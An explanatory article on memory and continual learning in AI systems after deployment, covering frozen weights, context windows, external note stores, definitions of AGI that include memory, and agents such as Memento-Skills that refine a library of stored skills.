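# Memory and persistent state in AI that learns after deployment

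## What a frozen model keeps and what it loses

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Its responses depend on its weights, the numbers inside the network that training sets. Developers normally stop changing the weights before they release a model. During deployment, when people use the released model, the weights stay the same from one request to the next, and the model is called frozen. A frozen model keeps everything that training put into its weights, but it loses whatever it works out in use unless something outside the weights records it.

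Research on memory and continual learning aims to let AI systems retain what they learn after deployment. Some researchers keep the weights fixed and give the system files or databases to write to, while others keep updating the weights. Much of this work concerns agents, systems in which a language model takes actions such as editing files or running programs, often over many steps.

### A correction that does not last

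Suppose a bookkeeper uses an assistant that runs on a frozen model. On Monday the assistant reads a supplier's invoice and enters 03/04 as the third of April. The bookkeeper points out that this supplier writes the month first. The assistant fixes the entry and gets the dates right for the rest of the afternoon. On Tuesday the bookkeeper opens a new conversation and uploads another invoice from the same supplier, and the assistant mixes up the day and month again.

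The model worked well on Monday afternoon because the bookkeeper's remark was in its context window, the limited stretch of text a model can take into account at once. The remark changed the replies that followed through in-context learning, in which a model's behaviour changes while its weights stay the same.

The model itself did not retain the remark even between messages. OpenAI describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless" in its developer documentation. An ordinary program around the model, called the scaffold, keeps the transcript and resends all of it with each new message. OpenAI can also store the transcript for a developer, but it still bills every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) in the conversation as input each time.

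Monday's conversation was one session, a continuous interaction within a single context window. On Tuesday the scaffold began with an empty transcript. The correction may still have been in Monday's log, but nothing added it to the model's new context. It also wouldn't have helped a colleague using the same assistant on Monday afternoon. The company that serves the model runs many copies of it at once, each running copy, or instance, has its own context, and the bookkeeper had corrected only one of them.

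### The comparison with amnesia

In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025; AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), the alignment researcher Seth Herd compares a frozen model to a person with dense anterograde amnesia, who keeps old knowledge and skills but cannot form new lasting memories. The condition is rare because it requires damage to the medial temporal lobes on both sides of an otherwise intact brain. When Herd studied it, most of the clinical literature was about two patients.

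Herd imagines employing someone with this kind of amnesia in an office. The person could do simple tasks with written instructions, but nearly every task has its subtleties. Even in data entry, an ordinary worker learns to recognise the common errors and odd cases, and a passing hint about two fields that people tend to swap helps a lot. The amnesic worker's supervisor can only write longer instructions. Developers of agents were doing much the same with prompts in 2025, and Herd had heard reports that it was just as maddening.

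The comparison with amnesia fits a frozen model better between sessions than within one. A person with dense amnesia loses hold of new information soon after their attention moves elsewhere, while a model can draw on far more new material within a session because its context window holds it. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for developers, lists a window of one million tokens for the company's current models. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million would be roughly 2,500 pages.

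The model does not use all of the text in its context equally well. Its accuracy and recall fall as the text grows longer, which Anthropic calls context rot. When a conversation nears the context limit, Anthropic's assistant Claude also summarises earlier messages to make room for new ones. If the summary left out the remark about the supplier's dates, the model could repeat the mistake before the end of Monday.

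The comparison with an amnesic patient also fails for notes, because a patient who keeps a notebook has to remember to open it, while a scaffold can put the relevant note into the context window before the model produces its first word. The scaffold can also give the same note to every instance. Files, databases and notes make up an external store, which an agent can write to in one session and read from in another. An external store is one form of persistent state, which is anything a system carries between sessions that affects how it behaves.

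In April 2025 Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory, which he attributed mainly to the agents' general incompetence. Consumer assistants have since gained more memory. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a list of saved memories in 2024. In 2025 it added Dreaming, a background process that draws on past chats, and by 2026 that process had reached its third version. Claude can carry context from earlier chats into new ones, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains how users can edit what it saves or turn the feature off. Memory is on by default on the Free, Pro and Max plans, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. A bookkeeper with one of these assistants might never see the Tuesday mistake. The mistake is still normal when the user has switched memory off, or when a company's own software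 calls a model directly and stores nothing.

### What counts as continual learning

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, defines a continual learner as an agent that undergoes persistent updates during deployment. This is close to a yes-or-no test, and it is easy to pass. The bookkeeper's assistant passes if it saves one line about the supplier's date format in a file that the scaffold loads at the start of every session.

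Agents can be better or worse at continual learning. Subramani and colleagues consider an agent effective to the extent that it updates constantly, gains useful knowledge and abilities efficiently from those updates, and keeps the abilities it already had. The assistant with its one-line file could do badly on all of these. It might need ten corrections before it saved anything, or it might save a rule for this supplier and then misread dates from the next one that writes the month first. Whether a system learns is a separate question from how well it learns, so "models cannot learn after release" and "models learn poorly after release" need different evidence. The first claim is plainly false of systems that keep notes.

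The definition also separates two kinds of loss. When a new session begins with an empty context, the system reverts to its earlier state and loses what it learned in the previous session. Further training can also overwrite existing abilities by changing the weights, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A frozen model is constantly exposed to the first kind of loss but never to the second, because nobody is training it.

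There is no exact threshold for how long an update must last to count as persistent. Subramani and colleagues would count updates within a single session that ran for months, if the lessons stayed in use for as long as the work needed them. A session that ends each evening is a weaker case. Other researchers draw the boundary elsewhere.

### Four levels, and the state behind them

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort systems by what changes and how long the change lasts. They distinguish frozen systems from three levels of continual learning: in-context, storage-based and parameter-based. They count any adaptation from one message to the next as continual learning, even in a short session, whereas Subramani and colleagues require a lesson to last long enough to be useful. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions from the developer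 and one-off retraining at a user's request, because they are interested in adaptation that is continuous and automatic.

A short formula covers all four cases. Let z be the system's internal state after a given turn of a given session, a turn being one message and its reply. The system's output to an input x is then a random draw from the distribution

p(· | z, x)

where the dot stands for any output the system could produce, and the bar means "given". After each turn an update mechanism may change z, using the input, the output and any feedback from outside, such as the bookkeeper's complaint. The same x can therefore bring a different spread of answers on Tuesday from the one it brought on Monday, if z has changed in between.

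In a frozen system, z contains the weights and fixed settings that the developer shipped. It keeps the value it had at release for every turn of every session, so the distribution of replies depends on x alone. Replies to the same x can still vary, because each is a random draw from that distribution. A system frozen in this strict sense would have failed on Monday afternoon too, because it would have treated each message as the first.

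The formula describes a system, a term Pacchiardi and colleagues use for one or more models together with the interface and configuration around them. A frozen model can be part of a system whose state keeps changing, as is the case at both the in-context and storage-based levels.

At the in-context level, z contains the weights plus everything in the session so far: messages, replies, documents and tool results. It grows with each turn and returns to its starting value when the session ends. The correction about dates was in z on Monday afternoon but was gone by Tuesday morning.

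In a storage-based system, z also includes the contents of an external store. On Tuesday it consists of the original weights, an empty transcript and the store as it was after Monday's session. Whether the store helps depends on three operations, which *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) calls formation, evolution and retrieval. Formation selects what is worth keeping from the session. Evolution integrates it with what is already in the store by merging duplicates, resolving conflicts and discarding what has little use. Retrieval finds what is relevant to the current task and passes it to the model. The correction could fail to reach the model because of a failure in any of these operations. If retrieval never finds the note, for example, the note is still part of z but has no effect on Tuesday's invoice.

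*Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent with frozen weights and an external memory that collected verdicts on its work and later corrections. With Mistral Large, the agent succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a baseline that retrieved text from a static collection. There was also an improvement with Claude Sonnet 5, and the agent solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. Results like these support the argument in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) that continual learning does not strictly require changes to the weights, as long as the memory can develop.

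At the parameter-based level, experience changes the weights inside z. The bookkeeper's correction would have shifted some of those weights, and the effect would still be there on Tuesday with an empty transcript and no notes. Pacchiardi and colleagues also include in this level any change to an agent's architecture, such as the way its component models connect.

How a model recalls past sessions gives a clue to whether it is using stored text or altered weights, which can be hard to tell from outside. In the discussion under Herd's essay, the commenter gwern argued in 2025 that ChatGPT's new personalisation feature was retrieving text. Users found that it either knew a detail from another session or did not, and that it seemed to draw on only a few sessions at a time. Retraining for each user would more likely have produced vague knowledge of all recent sessions. Another commenter, Sheikh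 Abdur Raheem Ali, gave a practical reason to expect retrieval. If a user had private weights, the company would have to send that user's requests to the machine holding them and could no longer use whichever instance was idle.

Real systems mix the levels. Memory stores and weight changes can belong to one user, or an operator can pool them so that one user's correction reaches everyone. Where they stay separate, two instances of the same release start out identical and diverge as their users and tasks differ. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want evaluators to study how a system changes over time as well as its condition at release.

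### Kinds of human memory and their rough counterparts

Writers on AI memory borrow much of their vocabulary from psychology. Working memory holds what a person has in mind at the moment, and corresponds to a model's context window. Episodic memory keeps particular events along with their time and place, such as the afternoon the bookkeeper complained. A searchable store of past sessions does something similar for an agent. Semantic memory holds general knowledge separate from the occasion of learning it, such as the fact that Americans write the month first. In a language model, most of this knowledge is in the weights. Procedural memory holds skills, such as typing or long division, and also corresponds mainly to the weights. Herd matches retrieval from a store with episodic memory, and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new material) with semantic and procedural memory.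 In people, these kinds of memory contribute to one another, and the brain gradually transfers some of what begins as episodic memory into the cortex.

These counterparts match the kinds of human memory only loosely. A context window holds far more than human working memory and can preserve a whole day's events in order, so within a session it partly serves as episodic memory. A text file can hold a general fact or the steps of a procedure as easily as a record of Monday's events.

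Partly for such reasons, Hu and colleagues consider the old division into short-term and long-term memory too coarse for agents. They attribute the difference to when a system writes to and reads from its memory, which need not involve two separate components. They instead classify memory by function. Factual memory records knowledge about users and the world, experiential memory improves the agent's problem-solving, and working memory manages the current task. They separately classify memory by form, which may be text, weights, or the network's internal numerical representations saved for reuse. Under this scheme, a note that this supplier writes the month first is factual memory in text form. A note telling the assistant to check an ambiguous date against the delivery slip would be experiential memory, and could be stored in the same file.

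## Why lasting memory is called a requirement for general AI, and why some disagree

An agent with frozen weights and a file of notes already passes the looser tests for continual learning. Researchers disagree more sharply about whether it could ever be artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. Those who say AGI requires lasting memory may mean any of three things. The definitional claim is that a system unable to retain new knowledge isn't general, whatever else it can do. The economic claim is that such a system cannot replace an employee, because employees learn their jobs by doing them. The in-principle claim is that a system that has stopped learning can never achieve certain things. A system could fail the definition and still do most office work, so evidence for one claim may be irrelevant to another.

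### Memory as part of the definition

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes the definitional claim precise enough to check. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this into ten broad abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of statistical work on intelligence tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and an AI that scores 100 counts as AGI.

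| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The 10 points for memory storage are divided into 4 for linking unrelated pieces of information, 3 for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. For example, a user might ask for the name of someone the system met yesterday, the main conflict in a film from last weekend, or an address from earlier in the day. The first category also includes applying a user's corrections consistently over time without reminders.

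Memory storage is the only ability on which both models scored zero. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who worked on the definition, expects ordinary engineering to close most of the other gaps. He thinks memory needs a breakthrough, but one on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024 rather than the deeper change brought by pretrained Transformers. He gave a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95 by the end of 2028. A model needs at least 5 points for memory storage to score that high, so the forecast depends on the breakthrough coming in time.

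The zero is a little odd, since ChatGPT had been able to save memories since 2024 and a text file can handle several of the sample tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues call long contexts and retrieval "capability contortions", meaning that developers use a system's strengths to cover for a weakness. They say very long contexts take a lot of computing power, strain the model's attention and stop working once a task needs weeks of accumulated material. They argue that retrieval looks up facts in a database and can't replace integrated experience. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

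The definition does not settle whether the assistant should earn the points if it completes the tasks by using a well-kept file. It should if the tasks define the ability. If the mechanism matters too, the definition includes a requirement about how systems should be built that the tasks don't test. *Continual Learning*, an essay otherwise sympathetic to the framework, notes that Hendrycks and colleagues give little detail on how they scored each ability. It also distinguishes storing an experience from learning from it. A home robot with a good log would know which plants it watered last week, but might be no better at looking after plants.

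Another complaint about the total is that a system with perfect marks elsewhere would score 90 with no lasting memory. Memory storage accounts for only 10 of the 43 points GPT-5 lacked. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that anyone should call a system generally intelligent if it retains nothing between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They warn that a system with 90 points and a zero for memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total.

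*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) rescores the same results with averages that give high scores less power to offset low ones than an ordinary average does. One of these, the geometric mean, multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. On memory retrieval, for example, GPT-5 scored 67% for fluency and 0% for avoiding false statements. Its weighted average is 40.2%, but its weighted geometric mean is only 0.3% (presumably a small floor under the scores keeps it above zero). If all ten abilities were averaged this way, a zero for memory would bring any system's overall score to zero or close to it, however good it was at everything else. How essential memory is therefore depends on the choice of average, which the test results cannot determine.

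Neither the rescoring nor the criticism has added newer models. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' official page for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Memory as part of a job

Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not predict automation. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, has made the best-known argument connecting memory with jobs. In a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel described spending more than a hundred hours building small language model tools to rewrite transcripts, pick clips to post and help draft essays. Patel rated the tools five out of ten at these tasks, and they stayed at five, whereas human editors kept noticing small things and improving.

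Patel compared teaching a model through prompts to teaching the saxophone through written notes. The teacher sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next pupil reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practised. Nobody would learn the instrument this way, however good the notes became. Patel expected summaries of past sessions to be too brittle for most work outside software. Even in software, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) would often undo an optimisation that he and it had worked out together, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

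Patel concluded from this that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

When Patel rewrote the first few paragraphs of a draft, the model began to make good suggestions for the next, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. This shows that learning within a session was useful and that losing it mattered, but it doesn't show that text could not have preserved it. The saxophone pupil gets only a description of other people's mistakes, whereas a new session could start with the rewritten paragraphs the model had learned from the first time. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied similarly, calling Patel's complaint a systems problem and not a learning problem. Lambert thought an AI given every post,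 tagged by topic and performance, could easily give useful advice on formatting new ones.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying under the essay, suspected that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs) would fix the podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet turned this into an easy product. He thought people learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. In his view, AI systems could do the same, and differed only in degree: they were worse at judging their own work and needed far more examples for each improvement. He also thought memory was not the main obstacle in most useful work. In mid-2025, agents still could not match a software engineer who had three hours for a task, which he attributed to poor agency and general confusion. Later progress supports this view, because agents have since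 moved from hours to days of work without any general solution to continual learning.

Another respondent, who had worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a 50% chance that AI would learn the way humans do by the end of 2028. In that scenario, AI first automates much of AI research, and the automated research then quickly solves continual learning. If so, AGI-level systems would produce lasting memory, and it could hardly be a precondition for building them.

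In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) revised the argument by pointing to the companies that build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argued that laboratories would have little reason to train in each skill beforehand if they were close to a system that learns like a person. In *What are we scaling?* (2025), he added that AI companies' revenue was orders of magnitude smaller than the tens of trillions of dollars knowledge workers earn each year. He attributed the shortfall to a gap in ability, not to slow adoption as others did, because he expected firms to take on human-level AI faster than they hire people. But unreliable judgement or clumsy use of computers would also depress revenue, so it is impossible to tell from revenue alone which ability is missing.

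Patel also became more cautious about what would happen once AI systems could learn on the job. In June he had thought that a model pooling the lessons of all its copies might become a superintelligence quite rapidly. By December he expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years after the first real progress. According to a passage quoted in a discussion on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, returns would also diminish, because the first thousand AI consultants might each learn a great deal but the millionth would rarely see anything important that the others had missed. In a later essay with eight predictions about continual learning, which StationLM summarises, Patel still doubts that any text passed between students would let the next one play the saxophone well.

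Patel's own team seems to have delegated some of the work. A sponsor's message accompanying Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, describes the team using an assistant, Grok Bot, which consults a file of Patel's preferences to suggest edits and then proposes clips for him to review. An advertisement is weak evidence of quality, and the team still employs editors. But the assistant gets Patel's preferences from a file, and it helps pick clips, one of the tasks the models had done at five out of ten.

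Herd makes a narrower economic point that is hard to dispute. If an agent works out how to do something important, its operator doesn't want to pay for the same reasoning every time, or risk the agent failing to find the answer again. Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, so that a solution costs c/p on average. If the problem comes up N times, an agent without memory costs

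N × c/p

while one that saves the solution costs

c/p + (N − 1) × r

where r is the cost of finding and reusing the saved solution. With attempts at $5 that succeed half the time, a problem that recurs a hundred times costs $1,000 without memory. With memory it costs about $15, if reuse costs five cents. The sum assumes that the agent can tell when it has succeeded, and that the saved solution still applies. It gives firms a strong reason to want some kind of memory, but a line in a file would do.

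### A world too large to learn in advance

The reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises the "big world hypothesis" behind their case, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. Whatever an agent has learned about the world is therefore an approximation, which the agent has to keep updating. Sutton finds the term "continual learning" strange, because before the current boom nobody thought of learning as a phase that ends. He estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence.

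When an assistant has limited capacity, learning after release can help even if the facts it needs never change. Suppose a firm deals with 1,000 suppliers, each with its own quirks, and hears from 50 of them in any month. Its assistant has room to learn the quirks of 100. If someone picks those 100 at random before release, the assistant will know the quirks of about 5 of the 50 suppliers it hears from this month. If it can replace old knowledge with new, it can know the quirks of all 50.

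This is a good argument for updating something, but it is less clear that the weights have to change, since a system can rewrite a file of supplier quirks every day. Such a store is also limited, as is the context through which the model reads it, but both may be large enough for a given job. The hypothesis also includes no claim about how often updating has to happen. A developer that releases a new model every few months is also updating its approximation of the world, though slowly and for all users at once. To establish the in-principle claim against frozen models, Sutton and Javed would need a further premise, that intelligence needs some kind of learning that text cannot supply.

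*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests a premise that might support the claim that general AI needs lasting memory. In-context learning probably recombines and adapts representations the model already has, while changes to the weights could build new abstractions. The essay makes this argument cautiously, and Steven Byrnes has developed a fuller one about the limits of fixed weights. The essay also offers an analogy for the other side: people learned to fly with engines and fixed wings, without having to work out how to flap.

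### The case for long contexts and good notes

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts this remark with Patel's pessimism. In a longer passage quoted by Khoja and Hiscott, Amodei explained that models already learn within their context. He said developers might train them to do this better, or even update the weights while the context is in use. His colleague Sholto Douglas went further and predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

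*Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a form of lasting memory that doesn't change the model's weights. An agent does a task with perhaps a dozen novels' worth of material in its context. When it finishes, it writes short memories, such as the fact that a company prefers German, which go into the context of every later session. It also writes detailed documentation of what it did and learned, and saves this to a disk where later instances can open it when they need to.

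Coding agents were already working roughly like this when the essay appeared, with mixed results. The essay attributes the failures to the difficulty of writing good notes. A model has to identify what information a fresh copy would lack and predict how that copy will respond to a short note about it. Early memory features saved irrelevant facts, and some models kept bringing up notes where they did not belong.

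The essay proposes training models for this skill. After a task, the model would write notes for new instances to use on further tasks. About 89% of these tasks would be similar to the original, 10% would be unrelated and 1% would be the same task. The reward would depend on how well all the instances perform, with a penalty for longer notes. The similar tasks would favour lessons that generalise, and the unrelated ones would teach the model when to ignore its notes. The essay only sketches this method and presents no experiment.

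In a hypothetical case, a model has a context of one million tokens and needs half of it for its current task, which leaves 500,000 tokens for memories. If it does ten tasks a day and stores 1,000 tokens of new memories per task, it fills that space in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which can inherit the notes, compress them and continue the work. If the first model stored only 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space would last 500 days.

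One advantage of notes is that they can be passed from one model to the next with almost no extra work. When a company has trained a model's weights on its own business, a new release lacks that knowledge, so the company must repeat the training, keep the older model, or use the newer one without it. The commenter gwern, replying to the essay, described another way for lessons to carry over. People who publish their working notes can expect later models to be trained on them, so that each release has been trained on more information about the work. The delay was still considerable, as one model gwern was using in 2026 had nothing in its weights from after May 2025.

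*Prosaic Continual Learning* also questions the comparison with people. Human working memory holds about ten items, so people have little choice but to move what they learn into long-term storage. The need would be much weaker if working memory never filled up in a lifetime. According to the essay, notes would fail only if a job required very large amounts of information that had to stay in context and could not sit in documentation, the job produced that information faster than context windows grow, and later models could not compress it.

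These conditions are useful, but they concern the amount of information, while Patel complained that an editor learns some things they never put into words. The essay concedes that notes will not make a model more intelligent, and leaves such gains to the next model release. Its case is therefore strongest for facts, preferences and procedures, which a person could write down for a colleague.

Some older objections no longer hold. When GPT-4 was new, Second Thoughts' *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component* argued that context windows held too little, that models could not edit or delete stored information, and that using an ordinary database as memory would require a major advance in training. Context windows have since reached a million tokens, and agents routinely edit their own files. But one of the essay's examples still describes a hard problem. Someone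 waiting for a cable technician remembers that the last repair worker had trouble parking, and asks their wife to take the car. A search for notes related to "cable box" could easily miss the earlier parking problem, because nothing in that phrase suggests parking.

Other people doubt that the argument about memory matters much for the effects of AI. In an article in Transformer, Lambert says that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free", and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that models without continual learning would still transform society. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, asks for much more in the same article. Liu wants a system to gather its own training data from new experiences, identify the problem it faces, and learn from it without forgetting earlier lessons. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence,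 also sided with Patel.

### What frozen models had achieved by late 2026

By late 2026, models with fixed weights often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The most telling result for memory came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which an agent has to work out the rules and goals without instructions. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning between calls. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it also carried out its solutions in fewer actions than the human baseline. Keeping more state raised the score by about 37 points without changing the weights. The result supports both those who say memory matters and those who say a scaffold can supply it, at least for the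 length of a game.

The consultancy Forrester declared on this basis that AGI had arrived. In 2025 it had defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concedes that Astra's learning "dies with the run", but still counts the model as AGI. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, such learning would earn no credit on a question about the previous day. Earlier in 2026, Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* had answered no on the most prominent definitions, because models were still worse than almost everyone at some mental tasks. The claim that AGI requires lasting memory by definition therefore holds only for people whose definition includes memory. No achievement could refute it, and it predicts very little about what a system without lasting memory will be able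 to do.

The claim that general AI in principle requires lasting memory has had to become narrower, because it is false if it means that a frozen model cannot produce new knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

Nobody knows yet whether a system could build on its own discoveries for years with only text to connect them, as a scientific field does. Developers keep replacing the model, so nobody has had the chance to find out. This narrower version of the in-principle claim therefore remains a conjecture.

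The evidence on the economic claim has a similar gap. Herd suggested in 2025 that the tasks used by METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, may in effect have been selected for needing little memory. A self-contained software problem can be long and still give a newcomer everything needed to solve it, and so can a conjecture whose statement and background are public. In a job, much of what matters is known only inside the firm and takes time to learn. A day-long coding task cannot measure whether an agent does better in its tenth month than in its first.

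In September 2026, people who run AI laboratories still listed continual learning among the unsolved problems, though with less alarm than Patel had in 2025. Patel asked three of them which technical obstacle would most likely explain a world without superintelligence in 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, described a scenario in which systems excel at whatever people benchmark but fail to generalise beyond it, and continual learning proves extremely hard. Millidge considered this unlikely. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, agreed with the scenario and put more weight on poor judgement and on models' inability to check their own work well enough. Schulman said a model might write far more code than a person without making that person a hundred times more productive. The founders of Engram, a memory startup with a commercial interest in the problem,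 were more emphatic. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, they say the bottleneck is understanding new and changing contexts, more than raw intelligence.

The claim that AI without human-like learning can do little of the work people are paid for looks wrong for software and parts of research. A weaker claim is still plausible, that in jobs where the useful knowledge is specific to a workplace, slow to gather and hard to write down, a system that retains it should be worth much more than one that starts over each time. Poor memory may also be one of several reasons firms don't hand over whole jobs to AI.

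## How a system with fixed weights can improve by keeping notes

An agent built on a model with fixed weights can get better at a job by writing down what it learns from one task and reading it before a later one. Most parts of this method date from 2023. *Learning on the Job* describes how Reflexion, an early system, had an agent criticise its own failed attempts in words and try again, and how Voyager, another early system, built up a library of skills as working program code. MemGPT moved text in and out of the context window, much as an operating system swaps data between memory and disk.

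Newer systems join these parts into a loop. The agent does a task, gets feedback, works out what caused the success or failure, and stores a lesson. When a similar task arrives, it retrieves and applies the lesson, then keeps, revises or deletes it.

### The steps of the loop and how they fail

Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant enters an invoice from a timber merchant as $1,200. Three weeks later the merchant complains that the firm has underpaid. The first page of the invoice showed a subtotal of $1,200, but the last page showed the amount due, which was $1,380 with tax and delivery.

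| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The task and any notes already loaded | A result, and a record of how the agent reached it |
| Get feedback | The result | A verdict, sometimes with a correction |
| Find the cause | The record and the feedback | A diagnosis |
| Write | The diagnosis | A lesson: when it applies and what to do |
| Store | The lesson and the existing notes | An updated store |
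| Retrieve | A new task and the store | A few notes that seem relevant |
| Apply | The new task and those notes | A new result |
| Revise or delete | The notes used, and feedback on the new result | A store with those notes confirmed, changed or removed |

While the agent acts, the scaffold has to record which pages it read and which figures it took from them. If the scaffold keeps only the final entry, nobody can tell three weeks later that the assistant never opened the last page. Feedback may come late, as it did here, or never, since a merchant who receives too much may not complain. A second model could check each entry immediately, but it might approve a wrong one.

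The cause of a mistake can be hard to find even with a full record. The assistant might blame a misread digit, a missed credit note or its choice of page, and would write a different lesson in each case. Even if it identifies the right cause, it can write a lesson that is too broad or too narrow. "Always take the amount from the last page" would cause errors in the entries for other suppliers, while "invoice 4471 was for $1,380" would not help with later invoices. A useful lesson would specify the supplier and where to find the amount due.

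The store may already hold an older note about the same merchant. If the assistant keeps both notes, it may later read conflicting instructions, and if it merges them, it may drop an important detail. *Learning on the Job* cites work by Zahn and Chana in which compressing an agent's in-context memory lost 60% of the facts and silently removed some constraints on the agent's behaviour.

Retrieval can miss a useful note. For example, a search for the merchant's name may not return a note that mentions only subtotals. Loading every note avoids such misses, but putting fifty notes about invoices in the context costs money on every task and makes the model more likely to overlook the one it needs. Even when the right note is in the context, the model may ignore it or wrongly apply it to a quotation from the same merchant, even though a quotation has no amount due.

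Notes can also become outdated. In June the merchant redesigns its invoices and puts the customer's running balance on the last page. The assistant still retrieves the note, follows it, and makes a wrong entry. The error will recur every month unless somebody traces it to the old note. But a system that deletes notes too readily may discard a sound lesson because the task failed for an unrelated reason.

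### How behaviour changes while the weights stay fixed

Let θ stand for the model's weights, x for the task and M for the notes in the store. Suppose the scaffold loads one note, m, for each task. It picks that note with probability μ(m | x, M), and the model then takes action a with probability p(a | x, m; θ). The overall chance of the action is

P(a | x, M; θ) = Σ μ(m | x, M) × p(a | x, m; θ)

where the sum runs over every note m in M. Writing a lesson changes M and leaves θ alone. In Pacchiardi and colleagues' formula, both are parts of the state z.

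To put invented numbers on this, suppose the assistant gets the timber merchant's invoices right 30% of the time without the lesson and 90% of the time with it. If retrieval finds the lesson for 60% of these invoices, the success rate becomes

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66

Improving retrieval to 80% would raise the success rate to 78%. Perfect retrieval would raise it to 90% and no further, because the weights determine how well the model uses this lesson after reading it.

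In *Memento-Skills*, Zhou, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the same relation to describe an agent with a growing memory. They treat the agent's situation and its memory as a single state. The next state then depends only on the present one and on what the agent does, so the standard theory of reinforcement learning applies. They cite a proof that, under certain conditions, a procedure for choosing among stored items converges to the best way of choosing. The proof does not show that the stored items are true.

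They also give a bound on how far such an agent can fall short of the best possible one:

gap ≤ 2R / (1 − γ)² × (ε + δ)

Here R is the largest reward for one step, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to later rewards. ε is the model's error when it works from a similar case instead of an identical one, and δ is the retrieval error. As the store fills, a new task is more likely to resemble a stored case, so both errors should shrink, and each further lesson should add less than the one before.

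The bound is too loose to predict performance. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 200. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, their discounted total cannot exceed 10, so once ε + δ reaches 0.05, the bound excludes no possible result. It is still useful because it separates two things an engineer can improve, the model's handling of a note and the search that finds it.

### A library of skills that the agent rewrites

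The agent in *Memento-Skills* stores its lessons as skills. Each skill is a folder containing a written description of a procedure and any prompts and helper programs it needs. The agent starts with five basic skills, such as searching the web and using a command line, and then repeats a cycle of reading, acting and writing.

To read from its memory, the agent passes the task to a router, a small separate model that selects a skill. If no suitable skill exists, the agent can create one. The frozen model then follows the skill's instructions to do the task. A judge, also a language model, compares the answer with the correct one and returns a verdict.

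Each skill has a utility score, equal to its successes divided by its total uses, which starts at a default of 0.5. The agent first updates this score, and if the answer was right, it writes nothing else. If the answer was wrong, the agent also saves a short general tip, and a language model reads the record of the attempt to find the skill most responsible. A second model call then edits that skill's files to add a safeguard or an alternative approach. If the skill has been in use for a while and its score is below a set threshold, the agent designs a replacement instead. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, a skill with three successes and seven failures would score 0.3 and qualify for replacement.

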